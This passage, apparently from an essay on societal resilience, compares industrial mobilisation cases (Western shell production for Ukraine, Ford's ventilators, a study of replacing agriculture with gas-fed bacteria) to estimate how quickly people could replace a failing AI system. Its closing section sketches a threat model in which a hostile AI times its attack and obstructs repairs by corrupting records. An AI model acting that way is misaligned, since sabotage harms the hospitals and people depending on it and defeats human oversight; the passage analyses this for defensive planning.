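At 36,000 a month, making three million shells would take almost seven years, plus the lead time. At 100,000 a month, it would take two and a half. Kancs uses the formula to estimate how long European countries would need to rebuild their weapon stocks to 1990 levels. Even with factories working as many shifts as possible, the estimates range from about 5 years for mortars to 19 for large warships. They assume existing machinery and American production rates, so they do not show what a country could do if it built new plants, as the Americans did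 in the 1940s.

The Western response to the war in Ukraine shows how fast rich countries move when the danger is serious but not obviously their own. They had money, a simple product to make and four years. Optimists could fairly object that these countries never really mobilised. Their governments did not stop car production or ration steel, their citizens were not under attack, and they would surely try harder if their own hospitals and power stations were failing. But they might respond to a disputed warning about an AI system that still seemed to work much as they responded to the war.

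Pessimists can also choose cases that suit their argument. The quickest substitutions, such as a firm changing supplier in a week, attract little attention. Nobody has a complete list of emergency efforts, so nobody can calculate a typical time. The cases here suggest that factories can deliver within months if they already have a working product and suitable equipment. Otherwise, full production usually takes between two and four years.

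### Estimates built on the famous cases

Some researchers have used these precedents to estimate what industry could do in other disasters. In *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, Richards (2025) asks whether Americans could survive if every crop died at once. The most promising substitute is edible bacteria grown on natural gas. Feeding the whole country on it would take about 700 large factories and cost around $530 billion.

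The plants would need far more of some machines than American firms normally make. Spray dryers would cost 16 times the industry's annual sales, and industrial chillers more than 60 times. Other manufacturers would have to help, and Richards uses Ford's ventilators to judge how much they could contribute. Ford's plant made $336 million worth in five months. Scaled up to a year, that is

$336 million × 12/5 ≈ $806 million,

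or about 73% of what the plant produced annually before the pandemic. Ford also said it could have continued at 30,000 ventilators a month, which would bring the first year's total to more than $1.7 billion. On those figures, a factory can switch to an unfamiliar product and make about as much as before, measured in dollars.

Richards doubts that the comparison is fair. The government was buying in an emergency, so the price was probably inflated. Ford also had help from General Electric, and perhaps from its other plants, whose lost output should count as a cost. Measuring output by price also counts the Ford ventilators at the full $336 million, even though they were too basic for most of the patients they were meant to save.

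The paper's other precedent is less reliable. Richards writes that in 1940 the military gave car makers a $9.2 billion order for warplanes, equal to about 0.7% of GDP, and that they filled it within a year. American GDP was then about $100 billion, so the order would have been closer to 9%. The car makers also could not have filled it that quickly, because the new combat-aircraft plants had not yet produced a plane when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Errors like these make a famous success look faster and easier than it was. Richards calls this historical review very preliminary and would want more research before becoming too optimistic.

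Richards's estimate of construction time is more useful, because it adds up the steps of an actual project. Engineers at Synonym Bio calculated that a first plant would take almost 50 months, and a later one about 42. If every step went much faster, the times would fall to about 29 and 22 months. Waiving permits would save no time on the first plant, because other work would still delay it. A faster ramp-up would save five and a half months, more than any other change.

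With strict rationing, America's stored food would last about 22 months if the crops died in September, just before the main harvest, and only the most optimistic schedule comes close to that. If the crops died in December, the food would last almost 70 months, and even the slowest schedule would leave more than a year to spare. Richards also assumes that industry is otherwise undamaged. A government could draw up a similar schedule for replacing a particular AI system, which would be a better guide than accounts of wartime bomber production.

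### When an adversary picks the date

A crop disease would strike in September or December by chance, but a hostile AI could wait for September. It could also obstruct the repairs, for example by corrupting the records that staff needed. In the invented example, if the AI waited until the hospitals had only 300 units in stock, they would run out on day 17 even with the practised staff. If it then kept the staff's output from rising at all, the hospitals would run out on day 15.

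But an AI that waits for a better moment to attack risks being discovered or replaced by a newer model. It also cannot rehearse an attack on a whole society, so it has to guess how quickly people would adapt. The German navy guessed badly in 1917 despite careful calculations. Open sabotage would also end any debate about whether the AI was dangerous.

This reply is strongest where people have kept their fallbacks in working order, because the attacker then has a real chance of failing. It is weaker where they have not, as in a hospital where an AI has run the scheduling for ten years and might have better records than the managers of how few staff could still do it.
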